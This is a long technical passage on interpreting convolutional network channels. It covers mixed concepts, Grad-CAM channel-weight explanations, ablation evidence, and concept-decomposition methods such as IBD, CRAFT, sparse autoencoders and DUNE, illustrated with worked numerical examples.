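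A channel can respond to different inputs and still encode a single, easily named concept, though. InceptionV1, for example, has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which inhibit each other over several layers. The network then combines them in channels that respond to dog heads facing either way.

### Other explanations of mixing

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) still gives superposition as the reason one neuron responds to several concepts. But a channel can mix concepts, or appear to, for other reasons.

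**Rotated axes.** Two concepts can have perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the two channels. Both channels then respond to both concepts, even though there is a channel available for each and the concepts do not interfere. Shi and colleagues do not count this as superposition, because rotating the layer back separates the concepts completely. A ReLU makes such arrangements less likely but does not rule them out.

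**Accidents of training.** *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights caused mixing even though the network had enough capacity to avoid it. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), several features happen to line up with the same neuron early in training, and further training reinforces the overlap. If 100 concepts were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 channels, we should expect about five pairs to share a channel, even though at least 900 channels would be unused.

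A channel can seem to mix concepts when it detects a single pattern that has no common name. Some InceptionV1 channels respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth areas on the other. Olah and colleagues had not expected these channels and at first found them confusing. The channels seem to help find the edges of objects, especially in front of a blurred background. Someone who labelled them by the objects in their top images might list a dozen unrelated things. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models, where a neuron that seems to respond to several concepts may be responding to one word with several meanings.

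Neuroscience has a similar ambiguous case. Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", a human brain cell that also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow. The cell might respond to the two actresses as separate concepts, or to the single concept of *Friends*, the sitcom in which both starred.

Some concepts need more than one dimension. A curve, for example, has an orientation, and InceptionV1 represents curves with a family of channels that each respond to a range of orientations and together cover all 360 degrees. When Olah and colleagues rotated an image of a curve, one channel's response weakened and the next channel in the family responded more strongly. Net2Vec would find that "curve" needs a combination of channels, even though none of them mixes unrelated concepts.

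### Which evidence would tell them apart?

Several of these explanations can be true of the same network, or even the same channel, but they predict different results.

| Explanation | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Superposition | Later layers can read out more concepts than the layer has channels, and forcing the channels to be pure increases the error |
| Accident of training | Mixing persists when there are channels to spare, and different concepts end up together after each new random start |
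| Rotated axes | One rotation of the layer gives every concept its own axis |
| Pattern without a name | Images with the pattern but none of the familiar objects activate the channel |
| Several dimensions | Changing one property gradually, such as orientation, moves the activity from channel to channel |

The images generated to activate the cat-and-car channel are good evidence that it isn't responding to an unnamed pattern that cats and cars share. The rotation test clearly favours explaining the curve detectors by a concept with several dimensions.

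It is much harder to distinguish superposition from accidental sharing. The most direct measure of superposition compares the directions of all the features, but *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that this requires knowing how features map to neurons, which nobody knows for a real network. Widening a layer doesn't settle the question either, because it should reduce both. Doubling the 1,000 channels in the calculation above would halve the expected number of pairs that share a channel by accident, and superposition should also decrease unless the network uses the new channels for more concepts. When Zhou and colleagues tripled the number of channels in AlexNet's conv5, more concepts had a matching channel, which fits either explanation.

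Comparing networks trained from different random starts would be more informative. If channels mix concepts by accident, the pairs should differ each time, but if superposition is the cause, they should tend to be concepts that rarely occur together. Changing the training images would test this more directly. If cars and dogs often appeared close together, encoding both in one channel would cause more errors, and a network with the same number of channels should separate them. Removing the mixing would also help distinguish the two explanations. If mixing is only an accident, removing it should increase the error little or not at all. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, a penalty on the hidden activations removed superposition but increased the error.

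## Can a channel's weight be read as the importance of a concept?

Mixed channels don't harm a Grad-CAM heat map, because the map shows only the weighted sum of all channels. But they can mislead someone who interprets a single channel's weight, for example by concluding that the network relied on books because the "book" channel has a high weight. Selvaraju and colleagues interpret individual weights this way in the 2019 version of the Grad-CAM paper, where they turn channel weights into short text explanations.

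### Explanations made of channel names

They used a VGG-16 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scenes. The method has three steps:

1. Name the channels of the last convolutional layer with Network Dissection, leaving a channel unnamed if its best IoU is below 0.05.
2. Compute the weights α_k for one image and class, and sort the channels by weight.
3. Report the names of the five channels with the highest weights and the five with the lowest.

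Selvaraju and colleagues take a high positive weight to mean that the presence of the concept raises the class score, and a strongly negative weight to mean that its absence does. For a photograph of a bookstore, the highest-weighted channels had names such as "book" and "shelf", and the lowest-weighted had names such as "sky", "road", "water" and "car". When the network mistook a scene without any rope for a rope bridge, the important concepts were water and a bridge, which makes the mistake easier to understand.

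In another case, the heat map for "elevator door" correctly highlighted a door, but the text did not mention doors. The channels that detect doors had an IoU below 0.05, so they had no names that could appear in the text. The heat map still highlighted the door because it uses all channels, including those without names.

A channel with a low IoU can still be good at recognising its concept. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* describes a channel, also in a VGG-16 trained on Places365, whose IoU for airplanes is 0.09. A threshold on its strongest activation distinguished airplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

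The Grad-CAM paper illustrates the text explanations with examples and does not measure how often they are right.

### What has to be true

A high weight on a "book" channel supports the sentence "The network chose 'bookstore' because of the books" only under three conditions:

- The name fits the channel across its whole range, including moderate activations.
- Other channels do not carry most of the network's information about books.
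- The weight reflects how much the channel affected the score for this image.

Network Dissection names a channel from its top 0.5% of activations, so the first condition can easily fail. If the cat-and-car channel is named "cat", the explanation for a photograph of a car can mention a cat.

Even a good name for a channel describes only what normally activates it. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports an attack that imperceptibly changed a photograph of a ski resort and made the network classify it as a bedroom. The change activated channels for beds, heads and sofas where there were none, so "bed" would correctly explain the network's classification without describing anything in the photograph.

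The second condition matters because most concepts involve several channels. Suppose twenty channels share the concept "book", each with a weight of 0.5, while five other concepts have one channel each, with a weight of 1. If every channel has a mean activation of 1, the book channels add 10 to the score of a CAM network and the other five channels add 5. The five highest weights all belong to the other concepts, so the explanation leaves out books.

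### High weights on silent channels

The third condition can fail even if every channel is pure. Consider a CAM network with five channels and the following values for a photograph of a bookstore:

| Name of channel | Weight w_k | Mean activation F_k | Contribution w_k F_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash register | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Book | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Shelf | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Floor | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| Sky | −4 | 0 | 0 |

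The score is 4. Grad-CAM's α_k is w_k/Z, so sorting by α_k puts "cash register" first and "sky" last. Both channels have zero activation on this image, so removing them would leave the score at 4. Sorting by α_k times the mean activation puts "book" first and "floor" last, and these products are proportional to each channel's contribution to the score.

Rescaling a channel also leaves the product unchanged. If the book channel's activations became ten times as large and the next layer divided them by ten, the channel's weight would fall from 2 to 0.2, below that of "shelf", but its contribution would still be 3.

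The weight alone measures how the score would change if a little more of the concept appeared. The sky channel's weight is −4, so adding a patch of sky would lower the "bookstore" score sharply. To say that the absence of sky *raised* the score, we have to compare the image with other photographs. If the channel's mean activation over many photographs is 0.5 and its activation in this image is 0, its contribution relative to a typical photograph is −4 × (0 − 0.5) = 2. By the same calculation, the missing cash register lowers the score. The result depends on which photographs are chosen for the comparison, and an explanation that lists only concept names leaves this choice out.

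In networks where the gradient varies over the image, Z times the average gradient times the mean activation no longer gives a channel's exact contribution. The earlier channel with the feature map (3, 3, 0, 0) and the gradient (2, −1, 0, 0) contributes 3, but this formula gives 1.5. HiResCAM avoids the error by multiplying the gradient and activation at each position before adding up the results.

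In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured contributions this way, position by position, for a ResNet-50 on 50,000 photographs. They mainly used integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path so that the contributions add up to the output. In every layer they examined, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations were. A very active channel could also lower the score, so activation alone is no better a guide to a channel's importance than weight alone.

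The size of a network's trained weights doesn't reliably measure importance either. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied single connections, which are much smaller units than channels. The largest 10% of connection weights overlapped by at most about 25% with the 10% whose removal affected accuracy most. The overlap expected by chance is about 10%.

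### Do the weights describe the image or the class?

In a CAM network, the weights α_k are the same for every image. A text explanation based on them therefore lists the same ten names for every photograph the network classifies as a bookstore.

In a VGG-16, channel weights can vary between images, but they don't vary much within a class. Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018), in *Choose Your Neuron*, computed the weights for 10,000 animal photographs. The rank correlation between two images' weights averaged 0.817 within a class and 0.076 across classes. Text explanations made from these weights would therefore mostly describe the class rather than the individual image.

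This stability was useful for the study's main purpose, which was to recognise classes from a description without any training images. The method has three steps:

1. Compute α_k for images of the known classes, and fit a linear map that predicts the list of weights from a description of the class, such as "yellow throat, black wings".
2. Use the map to predict the weights for a new class from its description.
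3. Add an output for the new class to the network, and adjust its connections until its gradients match the predicted weights.

The third step needs images to compute gradients, but they do not have to show the new class. For birds, ImageNet photographs gave a score of 37.0 and random noise still gave 30.2. The score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on known and new classes, which is high only if both are high.

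The table compares this score with the better of two existing methods. The researchers tuned the settings of both methods on the test images to give them the best chance. They retrained all layers of the "fine-tuned" networks on the known classes, but only the last layer of the "fixed" networks.

| Network | Animals, *Choose Your Neuron* | Animals, best other | Birds, *Choose Your Neuron* | Birds, best other |
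|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, fine-tuned | 48.1 | 38.2 | 37.0 | 36.0 |
| VGG-16, fixed | 36.1 | 42.6 | 26.7 | 31.6 |
| ResNet-101, fine-tuned | 40.5 | 34.9 | 27.7 | 34.5 |
| ResNet-101, fixed | 27.5 | 42.3 | 17.3 | 34.4 |

The method had the highest scores overall on both collections, but it beat the other methods in only three of the eight comparisons. Its predicted weights also matched the real ones only roughly, with a rank correlation of 0.2 to 0.5 on known classes held out from the fitting.

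The approach does not need single channels to have learned concepts, although the paper presents it as a way to combine the concepts they have learned. Rotating the channels also rotates the weights, and the linear map can be adjusted to include this rotation, so the predicted weights would match the real ones exactly as well as before. The new classifiers would therefore be equally accurate in the rotated network.

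Naming single channels does depend on the basis. Selvaraju and colleagues fitted a second map from weights back to attributes, gave it a list of weights that was zero for every channel but one, and named that channel after the top attribute. If the basis were rotated, each new channel would get a name based on a mixture of the old ones.

The second map also produced text explanations, which captured 83.9% of the attributes listed for the birds. This figure measures how well the text fits the bird, but it doesn't show whether the named channels determined the score. The weights nearly identify the class, so a map from weights to attributes can succeed by linking each class to its known attributes. In some failures, the channels were active on a yellowish area instead of the body part in their name.

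### Does the output depend on selective channels?

One way to find out whether channels with a clear meaning matter is to remove them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this for channels that respond mainly to one class. They measured a channel's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the channel's mean activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its mean on all other classes. A channel that averages 3 on bookstores and 1 on other scenes has a selectivity of 0.5. A channel that is active for only one class has a selectivity of 1.

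Morcos and colleagues then set one channel at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's error on test images increased. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a channel's selectivity and this increase was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to increase the error less. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective channels were no more important than others. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, and that such units may even harm the network.

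Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that most of the damage from removing a channel does not show up in the average over all classes. They removed single channels from AlexNets and ResNet-18s and measured the accuracy for each class. Removing a channel for beds from an AlexNet trained on scenes lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy for the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy by more than 10 points for at least one class.

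Both sets of results can be true because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes. If accuracy for youth hostels falls by 23 points and nothing else changes, the average falls by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Removing a channel that is vital to one class can therefore lower the average less than removing one that helps a little with every class. Zhou and colleagues found that the more selective a channel was, the less its removal hurt overall accuracy and the more it hurt accuracy for the worst-affected class.

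Averaging explains less of the result on CIFAR-10. With only ten classes, a 23-point loss in one class would lower the average by 2.3 points. Depth probably contributes to the negative correlation between a channel's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it. Morcos and colleagues found that later layers have more selective channels and that removing channels from early layers does more damage. Together, these trends would produce a negative correlation across the whole network even if selectivity made no difference within a layer. Most of the correlation came from early layers, and they found no relationship in later layers, where people use Grad-CAM.

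Removing anything from a layer will lower accuracy for the worst-affected of 365 classes, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the same layers. The worst-affected class then lost less accuracy than when they removed channels. When they removed the set of five channels that most reduced a class's accuracy, it fell by about 28 points on average, and with ten channels it fell by more than 40. Removing random sets of channels made almost no difference.

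They also tested whether a channel's match with concepts predicts which class depends on it most. They fitted a simple classifier to the channels of three AlexNets and tested it on two others, trained from different random starts. Given a channel's IoU with every labelled concept, the classifier picked the right one of 365 scene classes 38.7% of the time. Concept labels are therefore quite informative about a channel's effect, but the classifier was wrong for most channels, even with the full list of IoUs instead of a single concept name.

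How much a class depends on single channels also varies with how the network is trained. Zhou and colleagues used dropout, randomly switching off half of the layer's channels at each training step. Removing any one channel afterwards did much less damage, and far fewer channels matched a concept, but overall accuracy was only 2% lower. A network can therefore spread a concept over many channels and still classify almost as well, which makes a list of five names less informative.

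### Twenty channels out of 512

A channel can have a clear meaning and still have low class selectivity. A channel for snow, for example, may be active for ski resorts, glaciers and mountain villages, which gives it low selectivity even if it responds only to snow. Morcos and colleagues point out that they did not measure selectivity for features of this kind.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* provides better evidence on this point, using the same network design, training data and layer as the text explanations. For each scene class, the researchers removed each of the 512 channels in turn and ranked them by how much their removal hurt recognition of that class on training images. They then removed groups of channels and tested how well the network could tell the class from all others on new images, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

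| Channels removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The last column uses the ordinary test with 365 possible answers, where chance accuracy is 0.27%. The four most important channels for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The pattern was similar for other classes. Removing a class's 20 most important channels reduced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

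Channels that ranked among the four most important for many classes matched concepts better than those that did so for one class or none. This fits the snow example, since a concept that appears in many scenes is useful for many classes. It may also explain why class selectivity was a poor guide, because the most recognisable channels are often not specific to one class.

These results make short text explanations more plausible than the work of Morcos and colleagues suggests, because a decision about one class can depend mainly on a small group of channels, some with sensible names. But the researchers found these channels by removing them, not by sorting α_k, and did not compare the two rankings. A direct test of the text explanations would remove the five channels with the highest α_k and, separately, the five with the largest contributions, then check whether the first removal lowers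 the score more.

### Tests from 2026

Recent experiments again find that removing the channels most closely associated with a class reduces accuracy far more than removing random channels. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images for each class and set to zero the eight channels most closely associated with that class. Accuracy fell from 100% to 61.7%, whereas zeroing random channels reduced it by 3.6 points. For deer, the two drops differed by only 4.7 points. The network still classified most of the images correctly without the eight channels, so other channels must carry much of the same information.

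Melander and colleagues tested whether contributions are better than activations for choosing channels to remove. They looked for groups of channels that tend to contribute together and removed the highest-weighted members of the group most closely related to a class. The ResNet-50 stopped recognising the class after they removed fewer channels than when they chose channels by activation. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on the spider and hardly affected other classes.

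In a third experiment, *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reconstructed a photograph of a Birman cat from each channel separately and measured how much of each reconstruction lay on the tail. The researchers then removed 70% of the channels in different orders. The class probability was 0.61 when they removed the tail channels first, 0.83 when the order was random and 0.88 when they removed the tail channels last. The tail channels therefore influence the class probability, but the network still favoured the correct class without most of them.

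Such redundancy, as in the earlier example of two dog-face channels, makes it risky to judge a concept's importance by removing one channel. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that removing a single unit that separates function words from content words had almost no effect on a language model's output. Training had spread the distinction over many units, so the paper recommends removing the direction they share instead.

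## Do other units give better explanations than channels?

When many channels share a concept, the direction they have in common is a more natural unit of explanation than any one of them. Suppose the directions d_1, …, d_M approximately describe a layer's activation vectors:

a(p) = Σ_m z_m(p) d_m + e(p).

Here z_m(p) is the amount of direction m at position p, and the residual e(p) is whatever the directions leave out. Taking the inner product with the channel weights α splits the Grad-CAM map before its final ReLU:

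h(p) = Σ_m (α · d_m) z_m(p) + α · e(p).

Each direction now has its own heat map, weighted by α · d_m, and the residual has one too. These maps add up to the original map at every position, even if the directions are poorly chosen. Better units therefore cannot make the overall map more accurate, but they may help explain what a bright region consists of.

In the cat-and-car network with imperfect cancellation, the channel weights are 1 and −0.5 and the map is 4, 0, 0, 2. The activation vector is (4, 0) at the cat and (4, 4) at the car, so the directions (1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "car" describe both without a residual. Their weights are 1 and 0.5, and the map splits into 4, 0, 0, 0 for the cat and 0, 0, 0, 2 for the car. From this split, a viewer can see that the network counted a car as evidence for "cat".

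### Splitting the class weights into labelled concepts

The formula above divides up the activations. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, divided up the class weights instead. Their method, IBD for short, has three steps:

1. For each of 660 objects and object parts in the Broden dataset, train a linear classifier to detect the concept at single positions of the last feature maps. Its weights, rescaled to a standard length, form the vector q_c.
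2. Write the weight vector w of a class as w = Σ_c s_c q_c + r, where r is a residual. Add one concept at a time, always the one that leaves the smallest residual, and keep every coefficient s_c positive.
3. For a given image, compute the map s_c q_c · a(p) for each chosen concept and r · a(p) for the residual.

These maps add up to the CAM map. In networks without average pooling, the same procedure applies to Grad-CAM's channel weights α, but α depends on the image, so each image needs its own list of concepts.

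Each vector q_c detects a concept, while each direction d_m describes the activations that a concept causes. In the example, the cat detector is (1, −1), because a_1 − a_2 is 4 at the cat and 0 at the car, and the car detector is (0, 1). The class weights split into (1, −0.5) = 1 · (1, −1) + 0.5 · (0, 1), which gives the same two maps as before.

The two approaches agree here because the dictionary of concepts is complete. If nobody had labelled cars, the best coefficient for the cat detector would be 0.75 instead of 1. The cat's map would be 3, 0, 0, 0 and the residual map 1, 0, 0, 2. The credit a concept gets therefore depends on which other concepts are in the dictionary.

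For a photograph of a topiary garden, the concepts that contributed most to the score were "hedge" (21%), "palm" (8%) and "tail" (7%), and the residual made up 46%. The method can also expose dubious evidence. VGG-16 correctly classified one image as a crosswalk, but an airplane concept was among the main contributors.

Zhou and colleagues compared IBD with explanations made from single channels. They named the channels with Network Dissection and ranked them by their contribution to the score. Crowd workers saw two explanations of the same decision and chose the more reasonable one. On average, they preferred IBD to the channel explanations, and to CAM and Grad-CAM, for all four networks tested. The workers judged how plausible the explanations looked, so their ratings do not show whether the explanations are correct.

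A second experiment came closer to testing whether the explanations were useful. Workers compared one method's explanations of a ResNet-50 and of another network that had made the same decision. IBD helped them identify the ResNet-50 as more trustworthy than three weaker networks. IBD did better than CAM, but at most marginally better than Grad-CAM.

### Finding directions without labels

A labelled dictionary can contain only concepts that someone thought of in advance. For this reason, *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) looks for an interpretable basis without labels, though it acknowledges that labels may make the explanations more faithful.

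Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, find directions by matrix factorisation. They collect images that the network assigns to one class, including its mistakes, and cut them into crops. Averaging each channel over a crop gives one row of a matrix A. They then look for two smaller matrices without negative entries that minimise

½ ‖A − U Wᵀ‖².

The columns of W are the directions, and U contains the amount of each direction in each crop. Because the amounts can't cancel out, the factorisation tends to describe each crop with a few directions. The method requires non-negative activations, which a ReLU guarantees. People then work out what a direction means by looking at the crops that contain the most of it.

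If a direction is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorises their activations in an earlier layer to get finer concepts. To compare these with the original concepts, Fel and colleagues showed people five crops, one of which came from a different concept of the same class. Lay participants found the odd one out in 61% of cases for the original concepts and 67% for the finer ones, where guessing would give 20%. Machine learning experts scored 70% and 75%, but the difference between their two scores was not statistically significant.

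CRAFT measures the importance of a direction with a Sobol index. It multiplies the amount of each direction by a random number between 0 and 1, runs the rest of the network on the altered activations, and calculates what share of the variation in the output involves that direction, including its interactions with others. If the output is a linear function of the amounts and direction m contributes c_m to it, the index is c_m² / Σ_j c_j². Contributions of 3, 2 and −1 give indices of 64%, 29% and 7%. The index measures how strongly the output depends on a concept, but not whether the concept counts for or against the class.

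CRAFT can locate a concept by applying Grad-CAM to the amount of the concept instead of the class score. The resulting maps show what makes the amount large, so they don't necessarily add up to the Grad-CAM map for the class. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants", which often appear in training photographs of shovels.

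Fel and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people predict a network's decisions on new images. The table gives the accuracy of people who had an explanation divided by the accuracy of people who had none.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Types of leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and heat maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

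Combining concepts with heat maps worked best for huskies and wolves, where the task was to discover a bias in the network. For leaves the advantage was small, since two simpler kinds of heat map reached 1.13. For foxes, none of the explanations helped. The study did not test explanations made from single channels, so it shows that concepts can make a heat map more useful, but not that directions do this better than channels.

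### Sparse autoencoders

Matrix factorisation usually finds a few directions for one class. A **sparse autoencoder** learns a much longer list for a whole layer, usually with several times as many directions as there are channels. The idea is to recover concepts that the layer stores in superposition. In its basic form, which Cirillo and colleagues describe in their survey, it computes the amounts and the reconstruction as

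z(p) = ReLU(E a(p) + b_E),  â(p) = Σ_m z_m(p) d_m + b,

and training minimises

‖a(p) − â(p)‖² + λ Σ_m z_m(p).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second favours using few directions at once. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Many newer versions drop the second term and instead limit how many directions can be active. In the heat map, the constant vector b adds the same value, α · b, at every position.

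Most work on images applies sparse autoencoders to transformers, but some applies them to convolutional networks. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the last stage of a ConvNeXt that identifies types of aircraft. Several of the autoencoder's features corresponded to recognisable parts of aircraft. Others still mixed concepts, and the features showed only roughly where their patterns were in the image.

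### Splitting the channels themselves

Instead of replacing all the channels, one can divide a mixed channel into purer parts and leave the rest of the network alone. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* does this for channels that matter for two classes, such as the ResNet-50 channel for digital clocks and cauliflowers. The method works as follows:

1. Select a channel that the two classes activate through different channels in the previous layer, with a cosine similarity below 0.5 between the two lists of contributions.
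2. Make two copies of the channel. From each copy, delete the incoming weights that mainly serve the other concept.
3. Both copies still contain the shared weights, which would now count twice. Make a third channel with only these weights and subtract it.

The result is exactly the original channel, so the network's output does not change. On images of the first concept, the first new channel averaged 114% of the original activation and the second averaged −9%. On images of the second concept, they averaged −21% and 125%. The third channel was close to zero in both cases. The method needs class labels and divides a channel into only two concepts at a time.

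Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, removed both limitations. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the positions, across many images, where the channel is most active.
2. For each position, list how much every channel in the previous layer contributed. An algorithm then groups similar lists and decides for itself how many groups there are.
3. Create one part for each group. If an incoming weight clearly matters more for some groups than for the others, divide it equally among their parts. Otherwise, divide it equally among all the parts.
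4. Add up the parts to recover the original channel.

Suppose a channel combines detectors for whiskers, wheels and edges with the weights 2, 2 and 1. A cat patch produces detector activations of 1.5, 0 and 1, and a car patch produces 0, 1.5 and 1.

| Unit | Weights | Cat patch | Car patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original channel | 2, 2, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2025 method, cat part | 2, 0, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2025 method, car part | 0, 2, 1 | 1 | 4 |
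| 2025 method, subtracted part | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DUNE, cat part | 2, 0, 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| DUNE, car part | 0, 2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Both methods recover the original 4 exactly. In both, the cat part still responds slightly to the car because the two concepts share the edge detector.

Bağcı and colleagues mainly tested DUNE on DINOv2, a vision transformer, where they split each unit into about eight parts on average. They measured how well the presence of a single concept predicts a unit's activation on new images. The correlation averaged 10.5% for the original units and 34.1% for the parts. Splitting the weights into random groups gave only 13.4%, so the gain did not come merely from having more units. Classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%, but it fell to 81.3% with the sparse autoencoder that came closest to DUNE on this measure.

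Their results for ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network, are less favourable to DUNE. In the table, "similarity" is how closely the images that most activate a unit resemble each other, as measured by the network's own activations. "Prediction" is the correlation just described. Three AI models compared the units' top images, and their votes determine the rank.

| Units | Similarity | Prediction | Rank by AI judges | Accuracy |
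|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original channels | 9.9% | 18.2% | 6 | 86.74% |
| DUNE | 32.7% | 18.5% | 4 | 86.74% |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 25.7% | 29.8% | 1 | 86.70% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 30.4% | 33.0% | 2 | 86.69% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 23.4% | 27.5% | 3 | 86.67% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 17.4% | 19.1% | 5 | 86.66% |

DUNE's parts have more similar top images than the channels do, but a single concept predicts their activation no better than it predicts the channels'. Three of the four autoencoders were clearly better than the channels on every measure, and they reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 points. On this network, therefore, DUNE's exactness brought little practical benefit, and the autoencoders' units were easier to interpret. However, the test covered only one convolutional network and had no human participants.

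### How the parts share a channel's heat map

Whether a split channel produces the same Grad-CAM map depends on where its ReLU is. Write Ã_k for the channel's value before the ReLU and s_kc for its parts, so that Ã_k = Σ_c s_kc. Raising one part by a small amount raises Ã_k by the same amount, and the chain rule gives

∂y/∂s_kc(p) = ∂y/∂Ã_k(p).

The right-hand side is the same for every part. After averaging over positions, all parts therefore have the weight that the undivided channel would have at this point, α̃_k. Their maps add up to

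Σ_c α̃_k s_kc(p) = α̃_k Ã_k(p),

which is the undivided channel's share of the map. In the 2025 method, the subtracted part has the weight −α̃_k, and the sum is again the same.

DUNE's parts add up to the value before any ReLU, whereas people usually apply Grad-CAM to the values after it. The two maps can differ because the gradient before the ReLU is zero wherever the channel is inactive. For example, if a channel has four positions and is active at one, and the gradient after the ReLU is 1 at all four, then its Grad-CAM weight (the average gradient) is 1 after the ReLU and 1/4 before it.

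Applying a separate ReLU to each part would not help. For parts of 3 and −1, the original channel has the value 2, but the separate ReLUs would give 3 + 0 = 3. One can still divide the usual map exactly by giving part c the share

α_k · [Ã_k(p) > 0] · s_kc(p),

where the bracket is 1 if the channel is active at p and 0 otherwise. The shares add up to α_k A_k(p). In a ResNet, a skip connection also adds the block's input before the ReLU, and this input needs a share of its own.

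All parts of a channel inherit its weight, so the weights cannot show whether the cat part or the car part matters more. Later layers receive only the sum of the parts, so they cannot treat a cat activation in this channel differently from an equally large car activation. The parts' contributions can still differ, because the parts are active on different images and at different positions. A text explanation that sorted parts by weight, as Selvaraju and colleagues sort channels, would list the cat part and the car part together for every image.

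### Training channels to match concepts

Training can also make a network's channels more interpretable. Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020, replaces a batch normalisation layer. It rescales the channels and removes the correlations between them, then rotates the result so that example images of each chosen concept strongly activate one particular channel. Chen, Bei and Rudin report that this does not reduce accuracy, which is plausible because rotating AlexNet's channels barely reduced its accuracy once the later layers were retrained. Whitening also subtracts each channel's mean, which shifts the channel's zero point and can therefore change the Grad-CAM map.

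*Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) builds sparse features into a convolutional network from the start. It argues that a sparse autoencoder, with only two layers, is too simple to condense a trained network's activations accurately.

Requiring pure channels is likely to restrict a layer more than a rotation does, since a layer with more concepts than channels must then drop some concepts or become wider. Mikriukov and colleagues also note that networks with built-in concepts often leave part of the activation space uninterpreted, and that critics have found other information leaking through the concept units.

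### Would another run find the same units?

If there are more directions than channels, many combinations of amounts can describe the same activation vector. The three directions at 120 degrees from the discussion of superposition add up to zero, so the amounts 1, 0, 0 and 2, 1, 1 both give the vector (1, 0). If the channel weights are α = (1, 0), the directions have weights 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Multiplying each amount by its direction's weight gives contributions of 1, 0, 0 for the first description and 2, −1/2, −1/2 for the second. Both add up to 1, but only the second includes evidence against the class. A sparse autoencoder would favour the first description because it uses fewer directions.

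The directions can also change between training runs. Bağcı and colleagues trained each method three times on the same DINOv2 activations and matched up the directions from different runs. The average similarity was 13% for the basic sparse autoencoder, 59% for BatchTopK, 81% for TopK and 87% for the Archetypal autoencoder, which was designed to be stable. DUNE reached 92%, but this comparison favours it because DUNE has no random starting weights and its parts had to match only within the same original unit. CRAFT's factorisation is not unique either, and its algorithm may find a solution that isn't the best.

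Instability affects only how the map is divided, because the parts and the residual add up to the same total in every run. But if a part is labelled "dirt" in one run and something else in the next, the explanation is little help in finding out why a network made a mistake. Repeating the training and keeping only the directions that recur would be a sensible precaution.

### How much is left unexplained?

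For a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, IBD's residual averaged 65.9%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that most of the network's behaviour lay outside their 660 concepts, and that even a vast dictionary might leave a residual, because the network may use visual features that people have no concept for.

A large residual at least shows how much of the evidence an explanation leaves out. A list of the five highest-weighted channels also leaves out most of the evidence, but without showing how much. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) represents each concept by a group of directions, so a concept can have more than one dimension, and treats everything perpendicular to all the concepts as a final component. Every feature vector then splits into these components in exactly one way, and their contributions add up to the class score minus the bias. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network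 Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* adds a similar residual component to IBD's concept vectors, which works if none of the vectors is a combination of the others.

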